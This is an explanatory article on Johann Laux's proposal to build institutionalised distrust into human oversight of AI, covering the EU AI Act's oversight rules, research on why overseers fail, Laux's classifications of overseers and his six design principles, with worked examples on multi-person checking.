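# Johann Laux's proposal to build distrust into human oversight of AI

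## Human oversight and democratic distrust before 2023

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. Governments in many countries rely on it, and the European Union has written it into its AI Act. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) argued that the overseers are fallible too, and that institutions should plan for their failures from the start.

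Laux, a legal scholar then at the Oxford Internet Institute, published the article in October 2023. He took his model from democracies, which put checks on public officials in advance, on the assumption that any of them may be incompetent or badly motivated. He calls designing institutions this way institutionalised distrust, and the article turns the idea into six design principles for AI oversight. The article is theoretical and has no data of its own, so the evidence that overseers fail comes from other people's research, most of it older than the article.

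### What the law asked of overseers

Laux's test case was the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), better known as the AI Act, which was still a draft when he wrote. It reserved its strictest duties short of a ban for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 dealt with human oversight of those systems, which aimed to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights while a system was in use. As Laux sets it out, the article required overseers to be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They also needed the power to disregard or reverse an output, decide against using the system, and stop it while it was running.

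The draft required the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, to identify oversight measures and build them into the system where possible. The organisation using the system (called the "user" in the draft and the "deployer" in later texts) had to put those measures into practice.

This account of what a good overseer can do leaves open how anyone acquires these abilities, or how a regulator would recognise an overseer who lacks them. The draft called for "competence, training and authority" but named no qualifications, and it did not settle how far overseers may themselves use AI to check a system too complex for an unaided person. Technical standards could have supplied the missing detail, but Laux found nothing on how to make oversight effective in the 20 documents on AI that the responsible committee of the International Organization for Standardization had published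 by August 2023. He was fairly forgiving of the draft, reasoning that a law covering every sector, with no existing standards to draw on, may not be able to be much more specific.

It can be hard to judge whether a human should be able to override a machine. Some aircraft makers let the flight system block a pilot's input to prevent human error, while others always let the pilot override the system. Laux thought the first design was hard to reconcile with Article 14, though the article's safety aim could justify it for some steps in a chain of decisions. The European Parliament recognised the problem and proposed in 2023 that overseers should not intervene where doing so would increase the risks or harm performance. The adopted Act still requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*.

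Older EU law required less human oversight. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, but its main weakness is the word "solely". If software ranks university applicants and an employee formally admits them, the decision falls outside Article 22. An organisation can therefore avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities tried to close this loophole in their guidance, which says oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". Draft Article 14 went further by also covering high-risk systems that only make recommendations.

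Human oversight does not guarantee fair decisions, as the Dutch childcare benefits scandal showed. Tax officials used an AI system with human oversight to identify possible fraud. *AI under supervision*, from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, reports that the results were still discriminatory and that the authorities wrongly told more than 20,000 parents to pay back significant sums. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) lists among its "wrong assumptions" the idea that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system.

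### Why overseers fail

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) was the most thorough critique of such policies before Laux. Green, then at the University of Michigan, collected 41 policy documents on the subject. Twenty-three were passed or proposed laws, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned disputed American tools that score the risk posed by criminal defendants or the risk of child neglect. Twenty of the documents restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

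Green then compared what these policies expect of people with research on how people behave, and concluded that most people cannot meet those expectations. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges instead deferred too little, frequently overruling recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The obvious remedies also did poorly. Explanations of an algorithm's output sometimes made people trust it more when it was wrong, and training reduced automation bias without removing it.

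In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a structural problem that underlies these findings. Organisations usually automate a task because the machine does it better than their staff. They then ask the same staff to catch the machine's mistakes, even though judging whether a prediction is sound can be harder than making one.

Green also cites contrary evidence from an evaluation of the child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He accepts that better design can help, for instance by making people commit to a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, and considers it an "open empirical question" how good oversight could become. He defines human oversight narrowly, as the judgment a person makes at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. His criticism therefore does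 not cover auditors or public review bodies, a limit that matters for Laux.

Green also objects on political grounds that a policy of human oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe and supplies someone to blame. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld the sentence under appeal because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that courts have no reason to use a score that may not change any sentence. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) supports Green's point about blame. It traces many oversight failures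 to technical design choices outside the overseer's control and warns against human "scapegoating".

Green would keep people involved but move the burden of proof to the agency, in two stages. First, before adopting an algorithm for a high-stakes decision, the agency must justify in writing why it should use one at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the algorithm's role should be smaller when the decision requires more individual discretion or the algorithm is less reliable. The agency must also show by experiment that people can oversee the system, testing first laypeople and then the officials who will use it, and must keep monitoring them afterwards. Second, the public or a democratically accountable body reviews the agency's report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green's local model is Cambridge,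 Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

Laux agreed that the problem should be fixed at the institutional level. He was more cautious about what research had established, because some known biases lead people to rely on algorithms too much and others too little. As evidence of over-reliance, he cited an experiment by Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in which laypeople followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The effect weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm and their own judgment, and when they had expertise in forecasting. A preference for algorithmic advice is a bias only when the advice isn't good enough to justify it, so the London police are a clearer case of over-reliance.

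The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes then preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm was more accurate. Both experts and laypeople did this. Draft Article 14 warned overseers only about automation bias, which could worsen an overseer's existing aversion to algorithms.

In 2023, no one could predict whether people in a given office would put more trust in algorithms or in human judgment. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) reviewed research on trust in public-sector AI in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* and found evidence of both tendencies. In one study, respondents gave more weight to algorithms than to human experts when forecasting world events and reoffending. In another, Americans trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were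 less willing to bring a case before an algorithmic judge. Laux concluded that no general estimate of overseers' reliability was available and that each system needs its own tests.

Evidence published since then broadly agrees. AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care* summarises a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, in which accurate AI predictions about patients in danger improved performance by 50% to 60%, while wrong predictions made it drop sharply. Baba (2026), in the Japanese conference tutorial *人間中心の意思決定支援AI*, reports a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI often did better than people alone, but not necessarily better than the stronger of the two alone. A human check may therefore add no accuracy where the AI is already more accurate than the person.

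### Trust and whether it is deserved

Human involvement was meant to reassure citizens as well as improve accuracy. The Commission wanted them to trust AI so that they would use it. In an online experiment on nursing care in Japan, published in 2021, Naomi Aoki tested whether human involvement increases trust. Laux and colleagues describe the experiment in their review. Respondents considered care plans that officials would prepare with the help of AI. When Aoki assured them that a human was still in the decision loop, more of them trusted the AI-assisted plan over one made without AI. Explaining the government's purposes in using AI made little difference.

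An announcement raised trust in this experiment. The study measured people's trust before they had any dealings with the system, so the quality of the human's work could not have influenced them. An agency could in principle gain the same trust with an overseer who changes nothing, and citizens would then be less wary of a system that nobody effectively checks. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned that trust in AI might be "gameable" in this way. They also noted that no study in their empirical sample had EU citizens as participants, so it is uncertain how widely Aoki's result applies.

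Laux distinguishes trust from trustworthiness throughout his work on the subject. Trust is an attitude that people have or lack, and surveys can measure it. Trustworthiness is whether the thing deserves that attitude. The law can enforce trustworthiness to some degree, through audits and penalties, but nobody can order people to trust. Trust is well placed when the two match, but people can also trust a system that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. Maggetti (2026), in *Reciprocal trust and distrust in artificial intelligence systems*, points out that distrusting a system that works well has its own disadvantages.

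Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt accused the Commission of blurring this distinction. They argued that the draft Act in effect treats a system as trustworthy if its risks are "acceptable". Developers would mostly decide which risks are acceptable, and for many high-risk systems they could choose to check themselves instead of bringing in an outside auditor. Citizens may see the same risks quite differently. The three also objected that a developer assesses the system before putting it on the market, whereas an institution has to keep earning its trustworthiness through controls, communication and accountability for as long as it uses the system. The Act might still make AI safer, but their criticism shows that citizens cannot tell from a legal label whether their trust is well placed.

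### Distrust in democratic theory

Political theorists had worked on a similar problem long before AI. Citizens cannot inspect the competence and motives of everyone who governs them, but a society in which nobody trusts officials works badly. In a 1998 essay, the criminologist John Braithwaite observed that more trust also means more chances to betray it. He proposed building distrust deep into institutions so that people can safely trust each other in daily life.

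The jury is his plainest example. A court that seats twelve citizens instead of one allows for the possibility that some are corrupt, without accusing any of them. The court can still treat each juror with respect, because the verdict does not depend on one person's honesty. The same reasoning underlies the separation of powers, since no branch of government has to be virtuous if the others can restrain it.

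In *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (1997), the sociologist Piotr Sztompka argued that democracies breed a culture of trust because they institutionalise distrust. They have elections and fixed terms in case rulers try to cling to power, and independent courts in case rulers break the law. These arrangements act as a "backup or insurance" for people willing to risk trusting. A citizen who can vote an official out, or sue, has less to lose by trusting and better grounds for doing so.

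Bertsou (2019), in *Rethinking political distrust*, distinguishes the "liberal distrust" that theorists consider good for democracy from citizens' actual distrust of their governments, which Bertsou regards as a threat to it. Laux makes the same distinction. He wants designers to distrust overseers so that the public has less reason to. He also had to adapt Sztompka's theory, which concerns the political culture of whole societies, to the much narrower question of who checks an AI system. He condensed Sztompka's twelve democratic principles into six of his own.

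Sztompka argued that institutionalised distrust increases trust most when it stays in the background and people use it sparingly, only after serious breaches. Laux does not discuss this condition. If Green is right about how often overseers fail, the safeguards around AI would be in use much of the time.

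## Laux's two kinds of overseer, from 2023 to the 2026 revision

Green's criticism covered only the person who judges an algorithm's output at the moment it appears. Laux wanted safeguards for a wider group that includes auditors and appeal bodies, so he had to say who counts as an overseer and how their jobs differ. He classified overseers in the 2023 article, and in March 2026 he and Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, published a second classification that divides them differently.

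### The 2023 test

Policy documents already distinguished humans "in the loop", who take part in every decision a system makes, from humans "on the loop", who monitor its overall operation. In 2023, Laux instead classified overseers by whether their involvement could have changed the system's initial output. He calls people with this "counterfactual influence" first-degree overseers, and people who can only correct or reverse an existing output second-degree overseers.

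In a partly automated system, software makes a prediction and a person decides what to do about it. A judge who reads a defendant's risk score before passing sentence is a first-degree overseer, because the sentence depends on how the judge interprets the score. Laux set aside how well the judge does this. A judge who always follows the score is still a first-degree overseer, because the judge could have decided otherwise.

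In a fully automated system, nobody judges the individual case, so people can influence the system only before it goes into use or after it has made a decision. Those who step in afterwards, through reviews, audits or appeals, are second-degree overseers. The GDPR provides for this oversight by giving people the right to contest certain fully automated decisions and to have a human intervene. Partly automated systems can also have second-degree overseers, for instance when a higher court hears an appeal against a sentence.

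Laux thought the distinction could matter for liability, since making a decision and correcting someone else's may have different legal consequences. It was also unclear in 2023 whether draft Article 14 covered second-degree oversight. The European Parliament wanted high-risk systems to allow "thorough investigation after an incident", which would have covered at least some of it.

### Are developers overseers?

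Before a bank can automate its fraud checks, a developer has to choose how likely fraud must be for the system to refuse a payment. A threshold of 60% will block more payments, including legitimate ones, than a threshold of 90%. Once running, the system refuses every payment above the threshold without human review. The developer has therefore supplied most or all of the human judgment in each refusal, and meets Laux's test for a first-degree overseer.

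Laux did not want the law to treat every developer as an overseer, so he marked AI development with an asterisk in his table of oversight roles, meaning that its inclusion has to be decided case by case. He needed some such limit because counterfactual influence is a very broad test. The people who chose the training data and the manager who bought the system also affected the output.

Laux had a practical reason for including some developers. Draft Article 14 left the actual oversight to the organisation using the system. If the system is fully automated, that organisation may only be able to press the stop button, which Laux considered a very thin form of oversight. Many systems also change after release, as developers retrain them on new data or feed in users' responses. Laux argued that developers should take on oversight duties where these changes would otherwise make the organisation's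 oversight largely ineffective, but that the organisation should keep the main duty.

The adopted Act kept the draft's division of duties between provider and deployer, and its Article 26 obliges the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how far people over-rely on a machine. Although the Act mentions the bias only among the provider's duties, they read the Act as also obliging deployers to make overseers aware of the bias, to the extent that deployers control its causes. Like Laux's argument about developers, this reading ties a duty to the ability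 to influence the result.

### Layered oversight at Meta

Second-degree overseers can check first-degree overseers as well as machines. Laux's example is Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Software removes many of the posts that break Meta's rules and sends a smaller number to human moderators. A moderator who makes the initial decision on whether to remove a post is a first-degree overseer. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions in panels of five, is a second-degree overseer because it can only correct what Meta has already done.

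One of the Oversight Board's cases began in September 2020, when a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest with figures in police uniform attacking someone. According to Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, the company removed the post under its policy on dangerous individuals and organisations. The user appealed, and a second review upheld the removal, this time under the policy on violence and incitement. The board overturned the removal in *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

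An extra layer of review therefore does not guarantee a correct decision, since Meta's internal appeal upheld the removal and changed only the reason for it. A person's degree also depends on the task. A moderator is a first-degree overseer when making the initial decision on one post and a second-degree overseer when hearing an appeal about another.

The board was also worried about Meta's image banks, which are collections of banned pictures that software can use to remove matching posts automatically. Wrongly adding one picture can lead to many wrong removals. By Laux's test, whoever adds the picture is in much the same position as the developer who sets a fraud threshold, because a single judgment made in advance determines many later outputs.

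### Two ways to fail

Laux divides overseers' failures into two kinds. Overseers may lack competence, meaning the skill or resistance to bias that the job requires, or they may have the wrong incentives, which for Laux include lack of time and boredom as well as money and self-interest. Combining the two kinds of failure with the two kinds of overseer gives four areas of concern, which he labels A to D. The table gives examples of each.

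| | First-degree overseer | Second-degree overseer |
|---|---|---|
| **Lack of competence** | **A:** a doctor who knows medicine but cannot tell when the diagnostic software is unreliable | **B:** an auditor without the statistics to find bias in the software's treatment recommendations |
| **Wrong incentives** | **C:** a moderator with no time to do more than accept the software's suggestion | **D:** an auditor who goes easy on a company in order to be hired again |

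The distinction matters because the same remedy may not work for both kinds of overseer. A doctor using medical AI has to know medicine, whereas an auditor of the same system may need more statistics and less medicine. The two may also be prone to different biases. Laux infers from the experiment by Logg and colleagues that an untrained reviewer choosing between a machine and another person may side with the machine more often than an untrained first-degree overseer, who compares the machine's advice with their own judgment. He offers this as a reason to test particular systems, and no experiment in his article compares the two kinds of overseer directly.

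*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, including Baum, argues that overseers are effective only if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, know enough about the situation, control their own actions, and intend to do the job properly. Knowledge roughly corresponds to Laux's competence, and intentions to his incentives. Boredom is harder to fit into Laux's categories. If watching a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention, Sterz and colleagues consider this a loss of self-control, which higher pay would not necessarily restore.

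Laux's table also has no row for overseers who lack power. A skilled and honest person whose stop button is broken, or whose objections the organisation routinely ignores, does not clearly fit any of the four cells. Laux discusses authority elsewhere in the article, but as something the law requires of overseers.

### The 2026 revision

Baum and Laux returned to the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" because lawyers, engineers and psychologists were using them in incompatible ways. They define both by cause and effect. A human in the loop is constitutive, which means the process cannot produce an output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective, which means the process runs without that person, who can prevent, change or override its output from outside.

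Baum and Laux treat human oversight as always corrective. Besides holding a corrective position, an overseer must have been systematically prepared for the role and be able to monitor the system consciously and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks the AI creates. Baum and Laux admit that "substantially" is hard to define, because there is often no agreed measure of what is safe enough.

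Someone who has to click "approve" before anything happens is in the loop, but they aren't overseeing anything if they approve everything by habit. In these terms, Article 22 of the GDPR requires only a person in the loop. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight, which Baum and Laux take to mean a person who is ready and able to step in. A good overseer outside the process may therefore protect people better than a mandatory approval within it. But the outside overseer's job may be harder. Citing Bainbridge, Baum and Laux note that someone who only watches has to stay alert without the engagement of taking part.

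Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, summarise three times at which corrective involvement can take place. In synchronous oversight, people watch the system as it runs and can intervene at once. In asynchronous oversight, they review its work periodically, for example through logs or audits. In anticipatory oversight, they limit what the system may do, either before release or between periods of operation.

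Baum and Laux also consider how far a person still thinks independently of the machine. In what they call a complementary relationship, the person forms a separate judgment, as a judge does when weighing a risk score against the facts of the case. In a hybrid relationship, the machine has become part of how the person sees the problem. They describe an intensive care clinician who oversees a system that warns of deteriorating patients. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger, even when the clinician overrides an alert. Such a person may have every power an overseer needs and still miss the dangers the system misses. Baum and Laux think this combination is probably rare among overseers.

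Sometimes one person has to be both in the loop and on it. A driver, for example, may have to approve each change of route while staying ready to take over if the automated driving fails. Baum and Laux allow this but insist that the two roles remain distinct, because a person who helps to run a process has less critical distance from it and may have a conflict of interest. One remedy they give is to add independent overseers at other levels, who look for patterns across many decisions or check compliance with the law. The other is to design the system to show where the person's judgments differ from an independent benchmark. Neither remedy removes the conflict, and both assume that the organisation can pay for an independent check.

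### A hospital under both classifications

Suppose a hospital uses software that looks for bleeding on head scans. The software highlights suspicious areas and estimates the probability of a haemorrhage. There is no result for a scan until a radiologist makes a decision on it. A monitor watches the results and can veto one before it reaches the ward, but if the monitor does nothing, the result goes out. An auditor reviews the records every quarter. A developer at the company that made the software set the probability that triggers an alert.

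| Person | 2023 classification | 2026 classification |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | First-degree overseer | Constitutive, and not an overseer in this role alone |
| Monitor with a veto | First-degree overseer | Corrective and synchronous |
| Quarterly auditor | Second-degree overseer | Corrective and asynchronous |
| Developer | First-degree overseer in some cases | Probably corrective and anticipatory |

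The three people in the corrective category still need preparation and a real ability to intervene before they count as overseers in the 2026 sense. The developer is the hardest to classify. Choosing a threshold limits in advance what the software will do, which resembles anticipatory oversight, and Baum and Laux list adjusting alarm thresholds among the powers of their intensive-care clinician. But a developer who sets the threshold once and never sees the results is not monitoring anything. A developer who receives the hospital's error reports and adjusts the threshold between versions has a much better claim to being an overseer.

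Baum and Laux call the 2023 article an early formulation of their distinction, and Laux already wrote there of "constitutive" and "corrective" involvement. But comparing the two texts suggests that they have substantially revised the distinction. The best evidence is the change in how the monitor is classified. In 2023, Laux treated anyone who could have made the initial output different as constitutive of it. The monitor could have done so by using the veto, at least if the output is the result that reaches the ward, and is therefore a first-degree overseer. In 2026, a person is constitutive only if there would be no output without them. Results go out whether or not the monitor acts, so the monitor is now corrective, like the auditor. The radiologist is still constitutive, but that no longer makes the radiologist an overseer.

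Hospitals may find this hard to apply. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), including Baum and Laux, work through a similar case in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They separate reading scans from overseeing the AI. In their short version, the radiologists who use the software read the scans, while a senior radiologist and clinical safety officers oversee the AI. In the detailed version, the radiologists who report on the scans are also the real-time overseers. The two versions are compatible because they describe roles, and one person can have several. Still, when a radiologist rejects a false alarm, diagnosing the patient and correcting the machine are the same act. An observer could tell whether it was oversight only by finding out whether the hospital had trained the radiologist to recognise the software's failures and given them the authority and time to respond.

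The change also affects Laux's table. Cells A and C concern first-degree overseers, and his main examples were doctors, judges and moderators. Under the 2026 definitions, many of these people are only in the loop, so their mistakes now count as failures of the work itself, not of oversight. But a radiologist who cannot recognise the software's errors, or has too little time to look for them, causes patients the same harm under either definition. Gaube and colleagues list over-reliance on the AI and time pressure among the risks for reporting radiologists in their oversight role, which in effect keeps cells A and C for people who hold both roles.

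The 2026 definitions have one clear advantage in the case of a radiologist who is only in the loop. The hospital cannot present a signature on each scan as proof of oversight, so it has to prepare the radiologist for a second role as overseer or appoint someone else. But Laux wrote his design principles for overseers, so on a literal reading the new definitions would leave this radiologist outside them. The radiologist still has as much power over the patient as before, and Laux's reasons for distrusting overseers apply equally to people in the loop.

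## The six design principles of 2023

To address the failures in his table, Laux proposed six principles for designing an overseer's role: justification, periodical mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. He wrote them mainly for public bodies that use AI, but thought they could also be relevant to private companies.

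### From twelve democratic principles to six

Laux does not explain how Sztompka's twelve democratic principles correspond to his six, but most are easy to trace. Legitimacy became justification, elections and fixed terms became periodical mandates, and open communication became transparency. Collective decisions and the limited competence of institutions kept their names. Six of Sztompka's principles concern law and rights, including independent courts, litigation and due process, and Laux appears to have merged them into a single principle of justiciability and accountability.

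Laux's shorter list omits parts of Sztompka's. His periodical mandates keep the time limit but drop the vote that lets Sztompka's citizens remove their rulers. Citizens have no say in who audits an AI system, so they depend on complaints and lawsuits to hold an overseer to account. None of the six principles obviously corresponds to Sztompka's "universalism and fairness", and Laux's article discusses fairness mainly as something that is hard to measure.

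### Proof that overseers can do the job

Citizens expect officials to be good at their jobs, even when voting and public debate have given them the authority to govern. The principle of justification applies this expectation to AI oversight. Laux largely adopts Green's proposal for written justifications backed by experiments on overseers. The principle most directly addresses lack of competence in first-degree (cell A) and second-degree (cell B) overseers. Laux extends it to wrong incentives (cells C and D) by asking for tests of how incentives and motivation affect overseers' work.

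He did not think the draft AI Act could be read as requiring such tests, which can also be expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that an overseer has attended a course and has a stop button, but a trial is needed to find out whether the overseer notices the system's errors.

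A trial also needs a standard for the right answer. Laux considers avoiding deaths and injuries an uncontroversial standard for safety, but sees no comparable agreement on fairness. If an overseer keeps overriding software that refuses benefits to one group more often than to another, whether the overrides count as corrections or errors depends on the tester's idea of fairness. Laux concedes the problem and warns that written justifications can create "illusions of normative certainty", but this warning does not solve it. In welfare or criminal justice, where overseers have to protect people's rights, an agency can prove their competence only after someone has decided what a fair outcome is.

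### Rotating auditors and limiting their powers

Under the draft Act, developers who did not assess their own systems could choose a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to do the checking. Laux's principle of periodical mandates would rotate these auditors after a fixed period, so that they would have less to gain from going easy on a client in order to be hired again. The principle addresses only cell D, the incentives of second-degree overseers. Laux proposes no length for the period.

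Laux acknowledges that auditors who rotate may not gain the experience they need to judge complex systems, so the principle can make cell B worse. He suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence, which could be difficult in a new field with few qualified auditors. Rotation also doesn't address the problem of developers who assess themselves.

The principle of limited competence of institutions concerns their legal powers, not their skill. It reflects the suspicion that institutions tend to expand and abuse those powers. Laux saw this risk in both the notified bodies and the national authorities that would enforce the Act. An institution that understands AI better than others may gain influence simply because they defer to it. The draft Act had a procedure for challenging a notified body's competence, but using it could move power from an expert institution to a less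 expert one, which is hard to justify under Laux's first principle.

Laux's solution is to have several oversight institutions with similar technical ability that can check each other, possibly by competing in a market. He gives Airbus and Boeing, which disagreed about whether pilots should be able to override the flight system, as an example of useful competition. But the two companies competed over aircraft design and neither oversaw the other, so their rivalry is poor evidence for a market in oversight.

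Such a market could also recreate the problem that rotation is meant to solve. A developer that pays for an audit wants a certificate, so auditors may compete by being lenient. The people the audit protects are not the customers, so they cannot switch auditors. Laux expects competition to improve auditors' skills only to the extent that they compete on competence, and he does not explain how a market would ensure that. The idea would be more convincing if someone other than the developer chose the auditor.

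### Two checkers or three

Collective decisions, like Braithwaite's jury, reduce the harm one corrupt member can do. Laux adds that groups may decide better, because individual biases can cancel out and people with different experience notice different things. He cites Meta's Oversight Board, whose members come from various cultures and professions. But groups can become polarised or amplify their members' errors, so the rules for reaching a decision need care. He therefore expects collective decisions to help with incentives and is much less sure that they improve competence.

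Article 14(5) of the draft Act contained a rule of this kind for remote biometric identification, for example software that compares a face on camera with a database. The organisation using the system could not act on a match until at least two people had verified and confirmed it. The legal scholar Christiane Wendehorst pointed out that the draft gave no reason for requiring two people here and not elsewhere. Laux suggested that the purpose might be to guard against wrong incentives. He argued that if the purpose was greater competence, the law should require a third person, because combining the judgments of only two people almost never brings any gain.

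A calculation with invented numbers shows where this is right. Suppose each checker, working independently, judges 80% of matches correctly, whether the match is true or false. This is realistic, since *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* (Carragher and Hancock, 2026) reports average accuracy of 60% to 90% on many tests with unfamiliar faces. Two checkers are both right 64% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. If they settle disagreements by tossing a coin, they are right 80% of the time (64% plus half of 32%), no better than one checker. With three checkers, all are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time.

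This reasoning underlies jury theorems, mathematical results that Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, describe as the technical core of arguments that democracy produces good decisions. It supports Laux's call for a third member. But Article 14(5) requires both checkers to confirm the match, so they can't settle a disagreement by tossing a coin. This requirement changes the results considerably.

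| Rule (illustration, each checker 80% accurate) | False matches accepted | True matches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | 20% | 80% |
| Two checkers, coin toss if they disagree | 20% | 80% |
| Two checkers, both must confirm | 4% | 64% |
| Three checkers, majority decides | 10.4% | 89.6% |

Requiring both to confirm cuts the share of false matches accepted from 20% to 4%, but also cuts the share of true matches accepted from 80% to 64%. If half of the software's matches are true, the pair is still right 80% of the time, so Laux's point about accuracy holds, but it makes different mistakes. Requiring both to confirm may be the better rule where accepting a false match can lead to an arrest and missing a true one only to a longer search. Replacing it with a majority of three would let through more than twice as many false matches.

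Two people can also do better than one if they record how sure they are. In the first experiment by Carragher and Hancock, 113 participants judged the same 80 pairs of faces three times, on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same". Averaging the ratings of two different people improved performance, and averaging three improved it further. Unlike a plain yes or no, these ratings record certainty, so when one checker is certain and the other is guessing, the average falls on the side of the one who is certain.

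The adopted version of Article 14(5), on the European Commission's website, requires the two people to verify the match "separately" and to have the necessary competence, training and authority. The missing reason appears in Recital 73, part of the Act's preamble, which states that an incorrect match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. That reason fits the drop from 20% to 4% better than it fits Laux's suggestion about incentives. The recital also allows one checker to be the system's operator and both to come from the same organisation. They may then have the same manager and the same deadline, which would make them weak protection against wrong incentives.

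The adopted rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their freedom. The rule also covers only remote identification. The list of high-risk systems in Statewatch's *Annex I* excludes software that merely confirms that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission gives face recognition for finding public figures in media archives as an example of a covered system, so a broadcaster might need two people to check a match even where the police are exempt.

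All the gains in the table assume that the checkers make their mistakes independently. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call this assumption "notoriously violated" in real voting, and prove a more modest theorem in which large groups are fallible but still better than small ones. Two people who check the same machine's match share an obvious source of error. If one false match in ten looks so convincing that everyone accepts it, no number of checkers can bring the share of false matches that are accepted below 10%.

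Automation bias can produce such shared errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, half of them with an automated aid. Six times, the aid's advice contradicted the other instruments. Skitka's team had told the students that these instruments were always accurate and that the aid was not, but students with the aid followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six.

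Adding a second person may not reduce automation bias. *Check the box!*, an article on AI in personnel selection, cites a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to the bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the experimenters had told them about the bias and encouraged them to verify the system's advice. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed a wider set of studies and concluded that the bias affects teams as well as individuals and that training cannot prevent it. The crews decided jointly, whereas the AI Act requires separate checks. This should at least stop one checker from persuading the other, though both still start from the match the software proposed.

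### Complaints, courts and openness

The principle of justiciability and accountability gives people recourse when oversight fails them. Critics had objected that the draft Act gave individuals no procedural right to contest automated decisions, and both the Council and the Parliament then proposed a right to complain to a national authority. Laux would add appeals and possibly liability. Appeals address first-degree overseers' mistakes and incentives (cells A and C), while liability can also reach auditors and so covers all four cells. The draft already allowed parties with a "legitimate interest" to appeal against a notified body's decision, but Laux expected disputes over who has such an interest. A manufacturer that fails an audit clearly does, but a patient whose hospital uses the system might not.

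Doctors already face negligence claims, and Laux considered extending liability to overseers in other fields. He noted that the AI liability directive proposed by the European Commission in 2022 appeared not to apply if a human overseer stood between the AI's output and the damage. An organisation could then have escaped the directive by adding a person, much as it could escape Article 22 of the GDPR. Liability for individual overseers also risks the scapegoating that Green feared. Laux limited it to intent and negligence, but an overseer with too many cases and too little time can easily look negligent.

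People can complain only if they know how the oversight worked. Laux's sixth principle is therefore transparency about the overseers, whereas much of the debate about transparency concerns the algorithm. Organisations should disclose whether a human is really involved, since they have an incentive to pretend that one is. Some chatbots, for example, imitate the pauses and tics of human speech. If overseers use AI, the organisation should disclose this along with the methods and data. Laux also wants it to publish how it organises oversight and how overseers performed in tests, in a form that laypeople can understand. He argues that technical standards under the Act should require organisations to disclose overseers' performance.

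Laux expects transparency to help in all four cells, but its effect on trust is less predictable. If a city publishes a test in which its overseers missed a third of the software's errors, residents have a good reason to trust the system less. That outcome serves the goal of well-placed trust, but it conflicts with the Commission's hope that more trust would lead more people to use AI.

### The expected effects

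Laux summarises the effects he expects from each principle in a table, where he calls the first one "legitimacy" instead of "justification". A plus marks a positive effect, a minus marks a negative one, and an asterisk marks a very uncertain one.

| Principle | A: first-degree, competence | B: second-degree, competence | C: first-degree, incentives | D: second-degree, incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
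| Legitimacy (justification) | + | + | + | + |
| Periodical mandates | n/a | –* | n/a | + |
| Collective decisions | +* | +* | + | + |
| Limited competence of institutions | n/a | +* | n/a | + |
| Justiciability and accountability | + | + | + | + |
| Transparency | + | + | + | + |

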